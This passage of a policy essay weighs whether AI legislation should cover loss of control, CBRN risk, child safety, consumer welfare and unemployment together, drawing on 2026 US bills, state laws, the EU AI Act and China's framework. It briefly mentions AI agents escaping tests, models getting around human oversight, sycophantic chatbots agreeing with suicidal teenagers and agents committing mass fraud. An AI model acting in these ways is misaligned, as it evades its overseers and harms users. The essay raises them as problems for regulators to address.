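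The rule also assumes that the numbers in the matrix stay the same once the policy is in force. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that people change their behaviour in response to policy. AI developers might too, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that they could tune models to pass required tests without making them safer. The licence's 6 might then fall to 2. Acocella and colleagues reply that private reactions don't generally cancel a policy completely, but an official should still expect less from a test once companies know what is in it.

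Tinbergen's rule is too strict in one respect. Buiter and Gersovitz's *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy* shows that the conditions for reaching targets over time are weaker. Roughly, a government that can change one instrument every year has several settings to work with. But it may miss some targets along the way, which is easier to accept for inflation than for a pathogen.

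### One law, many instruments

The rule applies to the number of policy instruments, and one law can contain several. The US Social Security Act of 1935 set up pensions, unemployment insurance, aid for poor children and grants for public health, which several agencies administered. One AI statute could cover all five problems if it contained at least five suitable measures.

It is less clear what anyone would gain from this. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the media describe both Colorado's law on biased decision systems and California's law on catastrophic risk as landmark AI legislation, although the two have almost nothing in common. They worry that lawmakers will conclude that one omnibus AI bill is enough, and expect that many bills will be necessary. They also see why politicians might prefer the omnibus, since one high-profile bill can win more votes than a series of small ones.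 (How such bills have fared is the subject of "What happened when lawmakers tried to cover everything?")

It would also be hard to define whom a single statute covers. A threshold based on computing power would miss small companion apps, and wage insurance would be even harder to fit into the same statute. If the insurance covered only people who lost their jobs because of AI, someone would have to decide who they were. Economists with millions of payroll records can't yet say how much of the fall in young people's employment is due to AI, so a benefits office could hardly determine whether AI caused one clerk's job loss. Covering everyone who loses a job would be much simpler, but then the measure would have nothing specifically to do with AI and could just as well go in an employment law.

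### Where each measure acts

A single framework can cover all five problems by merging Curl and Rozenshtein's seven points of intervention into four and adding the wider economy, which they do not include.

| Where the measure acts | Examples | Problems it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Chip export controls, identity checks on cloud customers, security for model weights | Loss of control, CBRN risk |
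| Release | Safety tests, licences | Loss of control, CBRN risk |
| Product design | Age-appropriate design, break reminders, limits on data collection | Child safety, consumer welfare |
| Use | Fraud law, identity checks on buyers of laboratory equipment | Consumer welfare, CBRN risk |
| The wider economy | Wage insurance, tax incentives to keep staff, income support | Mass unemployment |

Measures at the development stage are easy to enforce because so few companies are involved. Curl and Rozenshtein report that Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use. Governments can count chips and keep them from particular buyers, which they can't do with software. Cloud providers can also cut off a customer immediately. But these measures are poor at targeting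 harmful uses. A limit on chips holds back medical research as much as weapons research, and a homework helper as much as an app that makes a lonely child feel guilty about logging off.

Rules about product design can make such distinctions, because the company that builds an app knows who uses it and how. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest borrowing from British gambling rules, which require online operators to regularly remind players how long they have been playing. Companion apps could show similar reminders. Regulators of medicines, cars and employment already have staff, tests and legal powers they could apply to AI products in their own fields. A product that crosses fields is harder to assign to a regulator. A health chatbot that also answers insurance questions might be subject to two conflicting sets of rules, and a new kind of product might not be covered by any.

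Making a biological weapon requires materials, so shops and delivery services may have the last chance to spot a dangerous plan before it is carried out. Screening orders is hard because almost all of them are innocent. Suppose online shops handle 100 million orders for chemicals and laboratory equipment a year, and ten are for a weapon. A system that catches nine in ten dangerous orders and wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent ones would flag nine dangerous orders and about 100,000 innocent ones. Investigators would need a quick way to rule out the false alarms.

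The main policies for unemployment have nothing to do with how anyone builds or tests a model. Amodei's proposed wage insurance would pay people the difference if their new salary is lower than their old one. A bookkeeper who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would get $15,000 a year. This makes it easier to accept a worse-paid job and start a new career. The United States used to run a less generous scheme for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that workers who qualified got back to work sooner.

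Wage insurance would not help the group with the clearest losses so far, young people who aren't being hired, because they have no previous salary to insure. Tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs wouldn't help them either. Amodei also suggests training grants and better matching of workers to employers, which could help. So could a subsidy for hiring people into their first job. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term income support, perhaps financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people a share in the returns on investment. Unemployment alone therefore probably needs more than one policy instrument.

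### Models, companies or uses?

Lawmakers also have to choose whether a rule applies to models above some threshold, to the companies that build them, or to particular uses.

Thresholds for models go out of date quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by Dean Ball, estimates that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in two years, and a threshold based on capability would cover companies far too small to handle the paperwork. A threshold based on computing power can miss capable models. Ball points out that many such thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Companies also update their models almost every week, so it isn't obvious when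 an updated model counts as a new one.

Ball therefore prefers rules for companies, which can cover everything a frontier developer does, including its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. The incidents of 2026 support this approach, since several happened during companies' own tests. A rule that takes effect at a model's release can come too late to prevent loss of control. Release matters more for CBRN risk, because that is when people outside the company get access.

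Child safety and consumer protection mostly need rules for uses and products, since harm can come from companies far behind the frontier. But if developers have no duties, enforcing those rules can overwhelm the authorities. In Ball's example, AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case separately, while the model's developer might face no consequences. Fraud is already illegal, so a new ban would add nothing, but the developer could stop thousands of frauds at once by blocking the agents.

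None of the three suits unemployment. When an employer hires two graduates instead of ten, the employer has not misused the model, the model has worked as intended, and the developer has sold a good product.

### How two AI companies divide the problems

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal law in June 2026, and neither plan treats the five problems alike. Under OpenAI's blueprint, federal law would cover severe risks, including cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. It would preempt state laws on the same risks. States would keep control of youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education.

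The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

Amodei would let the government block a model or reverse its release, but only on the four grounds described earlier, which don't include job loss. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a narrow list of grounds helps provide it. If officials could block a model because it threatened jobs, they could block almost any useful model, including one whose maker had fallen out with the president.

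He deals with jobs in a separate part of the essay, and Anthropic published separate proposals for testing and job displacement. The essay's five policy areas don't include child safety or consumer protection. So the two companies agree on a federal regime for loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse, but they handle the other problems separately or leave them out.

Both companies have a commercial interest in how these issues are divided. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's idea of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and consumer harms, which drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on a company that sells products. It calls the narrow scope defensible, because it covers the areas where catastrophes would happen, but also convenient. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the companies' positions, though. OpenAI leaves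 youth protection to the states, accepting that it may face fifty different sets of rules, and Amodei suggests taxes that Anthropic might have to pay.

The institute's criticism of the blueprint's terms is more damaging. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the blueprint's provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. It also doesn't define a "critical safety incident", which companies would have to report. Definitions like these can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the institute found that a reportable incident still had no agreed definition.

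The boundary between federal and state law is also unclear. Federal law would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and the blueprint lists misalignment among the risks that companies should evaluate. A state might require developers to test whether a chatbot agrees with teenagers who express suicidal thoughts. That rule would be youth protection, which the blueprint leaves to the states. But a model that has learned to please users at their expense is also misaligned, so a company could argue that federal law displaces the rule, and courts might take years to decide.

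Federal law could displace working state laws before the federal replacement is ready. The institute notes that California's frontier safety law is already in force, while some measurements the federal system would rely on don't exist. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until CAISI can do the job.

### One regulator for everything?

The best argument for a single regulator is that very few people can do the work. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes specialists whom AI companies pay far more than governments do. The institute thinks their pay and the need for secure computing facilities would limit CAISI more than the cost of running tests. Because only about five companies build frontier models in the United States, one team could plausibly test them all.

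Putting the work in one place would also help protect secrets. Testers need access to the models and to classified knowledge about weapons, and each additional agency with access increases the risk of a leak. A single body would also be more likely to notice when a measure against one problem worsens another.

Separate agencies can even stop each other from achieving their goals. Acocella and colleagues consider two players who each have enough instruments to control the same target but want different values for it. The game has no equilibrium, because the target can't take both values at once. If a consumer agency could order earlier releases and a safety agency could order later ones, each might keep undoing the other's decisions. Congress can prevent this by giving one agency the final say on release. That agency doesn't also have to control wage insurance.

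A regulator for all five problems would need specialists in virology, child development, consumer law and labour markets, and its director could focus closely on only a few things. Even CAISI's proposed job may be too broad. The institute warns that it would have to build several new kinds of expertise at once, and says that new agencies often underdeliver for this reason. If an agency also handled children's chatbots, urgent complaints from parents could crowd out slow work on loss of control, or a scare about rogue agents could crowd out work on child safety.

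Concentrating power also attracts people who want to use it. Regulators often defer to the companies they regulate because the companies know more about the technology. Ball thinks other groups are just as big a danger. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies have reasons to fear AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that protect their incomes, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check everything an AI writes. He argues that legislatures should settle these conflicts openly. But Curl and Rozenshtein warn that companies can capture sector regulators too, so splitting the work among existing agencies doesn't remove the danger.

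OpenAI objects to a "single institutional gatekeeper" and wants several sources of expertise. A second tester can catch what the first one misses. Suppose one agency with all the available experts would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, while two agencies with half the experts each would miss it 30% of the time. If either can block a release and their mistakes are independent, a dangerous model gets past both only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In this example, splitting the experts reduces misses as long as each agency misses less than about 45% of the time, since 0.45 × 0.45 is just over 20%.

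The example overstates the case for a second agency. Two agencies that rely on the same developers' data will tend to make the same mistakes. Even if their mistakes were independent, a second agency would lead to more safe models being blocked. If each agency wrongly blocked a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of them would do so 19% of the time. A cheaper way to get a second opinion would be to let outside researchers test models alongside a single agency, as OpenAI suggests.

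Ball's alternative is competing private certifiers, which government would authorise and supervise. Developers who signed up would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could hire faster than government, and Ball expects philanthropists to fund them where Congress might not. But his proposal is mainly about fraud, cyberattacks and physical harm, so it wouldn't replace a policy on jobs. The liability protection could also create a problem for child safety. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence was that the teenager had misused ChatGPT, so unless lawmakers defined misuse carefully, a certificate meant to deal with hackers might stop bereaved parents from suing.

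The case for a single body is therefore strong on loss of control and CBRN risk, which involve the same models, companies and testers, but weak on the other three problems, where consumer agencies, courts and labour departments already have most of the relevant powers and knowledge.

### One process for assessing risk

Several regulators can still share the work of investigating what is going wrong. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles and pipelines. It makes recommendations, while separate agencies write and enforce the rules for each. A similar board for AI could investigate an agent that escapes from a test, a teenager's death or a large fraud, even though different regulators would act on the findings.

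The transport board's rule on evidence would suit AI too. Its reports on an accident's causes can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the facts its investigators collect can be. Under the same rule, AI companies would have less reason to avoid looking for incidents, and families could still use the facts in court.

An investigation board wouldn't help with unemployment, because there is no accident to investigate. Giving assessors a legal right to companies' data, under strict privacy rules, would be more useful. Anthropic publishes figures on how people use Claude at work, but Amodei notes that governments have economic data that companies lack. By combining the two, researchers could check whether hiring falls where AI use rises. The same right would give them the chat logs they need to study chatbots' effects on suicide.

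Companies could capture a shared process by shaping its methods. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and under OpenAI's blueprint the companies would help define the benchmarks. Their help is hard to avoid because they employ most of the experts. The institute recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

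Assessment also can't replace the power to act. An evaluator that can only recommend may be enough for a misleading advertisement, because a regulator can order a correction later, but somebody needs the power to stop the release of a model that could help start an epidemic. That power can stay with one agency while the assessors report on all five problems, each in its own units, much as the EPA's experts kept their four lists separate.

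## What happened when lawmakers tried to cover everything?

The case for settling the five problems together depends on Capacity, the premise that officials who try will find a better overall policy. No legislature has tried in Lindblom's sense, by weighting the problems and comparing whole packages, though several have made the weaker attempt of putting many AI problems into one bill. Their record can show whether broad bills pass and what lawmakers leave out, but not what a comprehensive process would achieve.

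### The Great American AI Act

The main American attempt was the Great American AI Act, published on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it as a discussion draft, which lawmakers put out for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft covered frontier safety, the workforce, education, cybersecurity, research and work with allied countries. It included text from several existing bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

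The frontier part of the draft borrowed heavily from state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to cover risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger, and licensed private auditors would examine the largest developers every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, but no agency could stop a model's release.

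The draft offered workers much less. Employers would have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the share of job losses due to AI. Economists with payroll data struggle to make that estimate, and employers might prefer to give a low figure. Other sections would improve labour market data and support retraining, but none would replace lost income. The draft would also protect consumers by raising the maximum fines for fraud committed with AI. It included AI lessons for children but no rules to keep them safe.

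Zweifel-Keegan, in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, calls the draft "a grab bag, not an omnibus" and suggests reasons for some of the gaps. Another House package already covered children's safety. Republicans had come to see discrimination by AI models as an unacceptable subject, although a bipartisan House report had discussed it in 2024. The draft also left out the use of copyrighted work to train models, although the White House wanted Congress to address it. The sponsors seem to have chosen subjects largely by what they could agree on and what nobody else was handling, rather than starting from a list of everything that mattered, as Lindblom's official would have.

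### What the states would have lost

In return for these rules, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would have exempted laws that apply to everyone and laws about how people use or deploy AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office acknowledged that the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

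Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the clause would reach much further. The draft counted training, fine-tuning and the decision to release a model as development. Courts usually judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban effectively controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law already regulated. By the same logic, if a company can make its chatbot safe for children only by retraining the model, a state law that requires a safe chatbot regulates development.

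Bullock expects the draft would have displaced a Texas law against developing AI systems meant to produce sexual images of children. It might also have displaced chatbot laws such as Idaho's. Congress would have removed protections for children without replacing them.

Groups that rarely agree were quick to object. The table combines the objections in Roll Call, Bullock and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

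| Who objected | Main complaint | Change that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Turns a floor for state laws into a ceiling | Less preemption |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Too little protection to justify preemption | Less preemption |
| Tech Oversight Project | Trades away child safety and civil rights laws | Less preemption |
| Teachers' and flight attendants' union leaders | Blocks state laws at workers' expense | Less preemption |
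| Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican | Preemption is a "non-starter" | Less preemption |
| NetChoice, a technology trade group | Audits could expose trade secrets | Lighter audits |
| Public Citizen, a consumer group | No federal staff to enforce the rules | More staff |
| House Democrats' AI commission | Too weak for the moment | Stronger rules |

### Did breadth sink it, or preemption?

Five of the eight complaints are about preemption, and none is that the draft covered too many subjects. This suggests that preemption caused the hostility. But breadth can hold up a bill even if nobody complains about it. A House bill that deals with schools, layoffs and cybersecurity may have to go through several committees, and a chair who dislikes one section can delay the rest.

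On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules alone as the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office, in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, describes the bill as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", with narrower preemption and sharper rules on audits and reporting. Because the sponsors dropped the other subjects and narrowed preemption at the same time, the better reception that followed doesn't prove which change mattered.

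Bullock had judged that the June draft would do more harm than good, but he called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, praised the narrower preemption and strong auditing. Another supporter liked the focus on a handful of companies, but nobody quoted in the release welcomed the removal of schools or layoffs from the bill. Trahan's office picked the quotes, though, and most came from people who work on frontier AI. People who wanted the layoff notices had less reason to welcome the July bill.

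Preemption also made the draft bipartisan. By Bullock's account, Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that displaced state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and got a federal safety regime in return. Without preemption, there might have been no draft. The July bill would still have set a uniform national standard, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By December, a revised version no longer displaced stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor. The two facts may be unrelated, and Trahan says she is still talking to him, but they are what one would expect if preemption won the bill some supporters and lost it others.

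Bullock would have accepted one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports displace only state rules on those same subjects. He thought that child safety advocates and most of the AI safety community would then support the draft or stay neutral. On this view, the draft was hurt because it displaced more state rules than it replaced. Adding child safety rules or narrowing the preemption could have reduced that gap. A broad bill has some advantage here because it can offer more federal rules in exchange for the state rules it displaces.

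Narrow bills can stall too, however. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that by mid-September none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The June draft, for its part, was never meant to pass as written. So preemption explains most of the opposition to the draft, and breadth may explain why its sponsors split it, but neither fully explains why Congress hasn't passed a frontier law.

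In 2025, the Senate removed a ban on state AI laws from a huge budget bill and passed the rest of the bill the same day. The ban offered almost nothing in return for preempting state laws, and being part of such a broad bill didn't save it.

### Two other broad plans

On 18 March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a long draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a rival to the Great American AI Act. Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* reports that the draft dealt mainly with children's online safety and copyright, and combined several of Blackburn's earlier bills. The draft also required frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and companies to report layoffs linked to AI, which made it one of the few American texts that touched on nearly all five problems.

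The same month, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a short set of recommendations to Congress. It recommended protecting children, training workers, giving copyright holders a way to negotiate payment from AI companies, and preempting state laws. It also recommended that Congress rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. It barely addressed loss of control over AI.

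| Plan | Centre of gravity | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Children, creators | Support for people who lose their jobs |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption, children, creators | Binding rules for frontier developers |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frontier safety, workforce data | Children, creators |

Within three months, Washington had three broad plans that disagreed about what to cover. All three included some preemption and none has become law, so they are poor evidence on whether breadth or preemption is the bigger obstacle. A better clue is that Blackburn, when she began negotiating with the White House in June, asked for only a handful of measures from her draft. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, the package matched three of her four priorities: children, creators and communities.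 The fourth, alleged censorship of conservatives, did not come up in the reports.

### Trading votes

Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) first reported the deal on 8 June. The White House would get preemption of some state AI laws in exchange for supporting the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, age verification requirements, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised digital copies. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the preemption would last three years. Blackburn's office insisted that the preemption would not cover every state law on AI or child safety.

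Political scientists call this issue bundling, or logrolling when legislators agree to vote for each other's measures. It can turn two minorities into a majority. Suppose 100 senators fall into three groups, and each senator votes for anything with a positive total score.

| Group (illustration) | Senators | Preemption alone | Child safety alone | Both together | Both, if preemption also removes state child safety laws |
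|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants fewer state AI laws | 35 | +3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Wants child safety | 30 | −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Dislikes both | 35 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| **Votes in favour** | | **35** | **30** | **65** | **35** |

Each measure fails alone, but together they get 65 votes, more than the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. The deal works because each of the first two groups cares more about what it gains than what it gives up.

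In the last column, the preemption is broad enough to remove state child safety laws, so the second group loses more than it gains and the bundle gets only 35 votes. Bundling can also defeat a measure that would have passed alone. If 70 senators support a child safety measure but 15 of them would rather lose it than accept preemption, combining the two leaves 55 votes unless preemption wins over some of the other 30.

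Even a bundle that passes may be bad policy. If the scores can be added, the 65 winners gain a total of 130 points and the 35 losers lose 140. William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that when legislators make many such trades, all of them can end up worse off than if nobody had traded, because each is also harmed by other people's deals. The same thing happened in the committee example from the start, except that here each group knows exactly what the other is doing. Putting everything in one bill doesn't guarantee that anyone has weighed it as a whole.

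The real negotiation ran into trouble within weeks. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, and that factions in the White House disagreed about how much to preempt. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that wants relief from state AI rules, also objected, warning that preemption on these terms would be a "Pyrrhic victory" because the online safety bills would restrict speech. The technology think tank ITIF called for Congress to handle the issues separately in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026).

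The bundle was also a poor answer to the child safety bills' main problem, which was that the House and Senate wanted different laws. Each chamber had the votes to pass its own. The Senate had passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in 2024, and the House overwhelmingly approved its own package on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The Senate's version included a duty of care, which would make platforms take reasonable steps against harms from features such as endless scroll. The House's version did not, and Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identifies this as the central dispute. Preempting state AI laws would not settle it, though White House pressure on House Republicans might have helped, and Blackburn said the White House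 supported the duty of care.

### California passed separate laws

States have mostly not waited for Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

California treats catastrophic risk and companion chatbots in separate laws, both in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office and protect whistleblowers. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit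 images for minors. People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue.

Separate laws can each have the enforcement that suits them. A parent has an obvious reason to sue a chatbot company, while hardly anyone outside a frontier developer could tell that its safety framework is inadequate. Separate bills also let a governor sign one and veto another. In October 2025, Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from many companion chatbots. If both had been in one bill, he would have had to sign or veto all of it.

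Under this approach, nobody has to check which problems the laws leave out. Neither of these two laws addresses unemployment. A binding duty may also achieve little. Bullock points out that xAI complies with the frontier law by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make it publish more.

A narrow bill can fail too. In 2026, Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill that died in the state senate after the Trump administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator, so supporting the bill evidently didn't end his career.

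### Connecticut put them in one bill

Connecticut is the best American example of a state passing a broad AI bill. Its senate passed wide-ranging AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the lower house after Governor Ned Lamont objected that they would burden business. In 2026, the state enacted SB 5, which combined provisions on frontier models, chatbots and the workforce. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, employers that file notice of a mass layoff must now tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI.

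A state bill doesn't preempt state laws, so Connecticut's legislators could cover many subjects without taking authority from other lawmakers. That supports the view that preemption did more than breadth to turn people against the Great American AI Act. But Democrats control both chambers and the governorship in Connecticut, which makes any bill easier to pass. The layoff rule also requires very little of employers. A broad bill can pass if each part imposes a small enough burden, much like the measures that score zero or higher on everyone's ranking.

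### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act is broader than anything Congress has considered, and it took more than three years to pass. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a product safety law, with the strictest duties for uses such as hiring and medical devices. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating. The draft law was organized around particular uses and had no obvious place for a model with so many, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

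The law presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The details are in a July 2025 code of practice drafted by independent experts. It lists four risks that developers must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary but gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across American states and Europe that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

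The AI Act also has rules for children and consumers. It bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. It regulates AI that screens job applicants or evaluates staff, but not an employer's decision to replace staff with AI. Workers who lose their jobs depend on ordinary labour law and benefits, which are more generous in much of Europe than in the United States.

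The EU's AI Act complicates the case against preemption, because it prevents member states from adding conflicting rules on the matters it harmonises. But in 2021 there was hardly any national AI law for it to displace, while American states already have many AI laws. Preemption gets harder each year as more people come to rely on those laws, so Congress has a reason to act early if it wants a single national standard. Acting early also has a drawback, as Europe has found. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

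China has gone furthest in listing risks together. A national standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The risks it lists include loss of control, help with weapons, emotional dependence, fraud and effects on employment. The framework recommends measures for developers, service providers and users, but it isn't law. Binding rules are in separate regulations, such as the 2023 rules on generative AI services, which require providers to keep minors from becoming addicted. China's cabinet included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan.

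The table shows where each text has binding duties. "Partly" means a duty covers only one part of the problem, such as reporting layoffs. The Connecticut entries are based on the subjects the bill combined.

| Law or framework | Loss of control | CBRN risk | Child safety | Consumer welfare | Mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft only) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
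| California SB 53 and SB 243 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| China's framework (not binding) | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these jurisdictions imposes strong duties on all five problems. China's framework discusses more of them than the others do, but it requires the least. California's two narrow laws cover nearly as much as the EU's single broad one, so the number of statutes is a poor guide to how much they cover.

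The unemployment column has the fewest entries. The two American texts with an entry there only make employers disclose layoffs, which might improve the evidence but wouldn't prevent job losses or support the people affected. One reason for the gap is that remedies for job loss belong in tax and benefit law. Another is that they are expensive. A duty to publish a safety framework costs the government almost nothing, but wage insurance for a million people at $15,000 each would cost $15 billion a year.

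### Where Congress stood in December 2026

Lawmakers were still considering preemption in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Two days later, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders to oppose trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The signatories included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, and the advocacy arms of the Economic Security Project and the Center for AI Safety. They asked for binding government standards for advanced AI, independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further, and mentioned rules for children's chatbots as another issue that deserved attention. Although these groups together work on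 all five problems, they didn't ask for a bill that covered all five.

By early December there were three major federal proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

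Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

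The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs's office called it "sweeping" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Compared with the June draft, it would give the government much more power over frontier developers but has far less to do with schools and the workforce. In six months, the leading proposals had come to cover fewer subjects and had become much stronger.

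Lawmakers may still be too slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. In the meantime, the executive branch is acting without a new statute. Bullock warned in the summer, after the government abruptly restricted Claude Fable 5, that acting without one would lead to improvised decisions on doubtful legal authority. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The current Congress ends three days after that deadline, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced.

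## Is it better to go step by step?

Lindblom described the rational-comprehensive method to recommend an alternative. In the same article, he returned to the official who sets policy on inflation and imagined how she might actually work. She picks one fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and perhaps considers one or two others. She compares the few policies that occur to her, most of them familiar from old debates, and uses experience of small past changes to predict what another would do. Then she chooses a policy, expecting to choose again once she sees the results.

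Lindblom called this the method of successive limited comparisons, though it is usually called incrementalism. Officials who use it work out their values while comparing specific policies. For example, a legislator who accepts slightly less privacy in exchange for age checks on chatbots has decided how much privacy to give up in that case, without having to say what privacy is worth in general. The analysis deliberately leaves out many outcomes, options and values. In the University of Utah's summary, the usual test of a good policy is that analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to a shared goal. Stix and Maas recommended the same kind of agreement for AI.

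According to Pal's *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom justified leaving out values on the grounds that every important interest has a watchdog, so somebody else will defend what one agency ignores. Pal has no doubt that Lindblom, an economist, had markets in mind, where people pursuing their own ends can produce a tolerable result that nobody planned.

The argument for going step by step can be laid out like this:

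1. **Feedback:** small steps soon show whether they are working.
2. **Correction:** people can adjust or undo a step that turns out badly.
3. **Watchdogs:** somebody speaks up for each important interest that a step would harm.
4. **Improvement:** therefore a series of small steps will tend to make policy better, although nobody has weighed all the goals at once.

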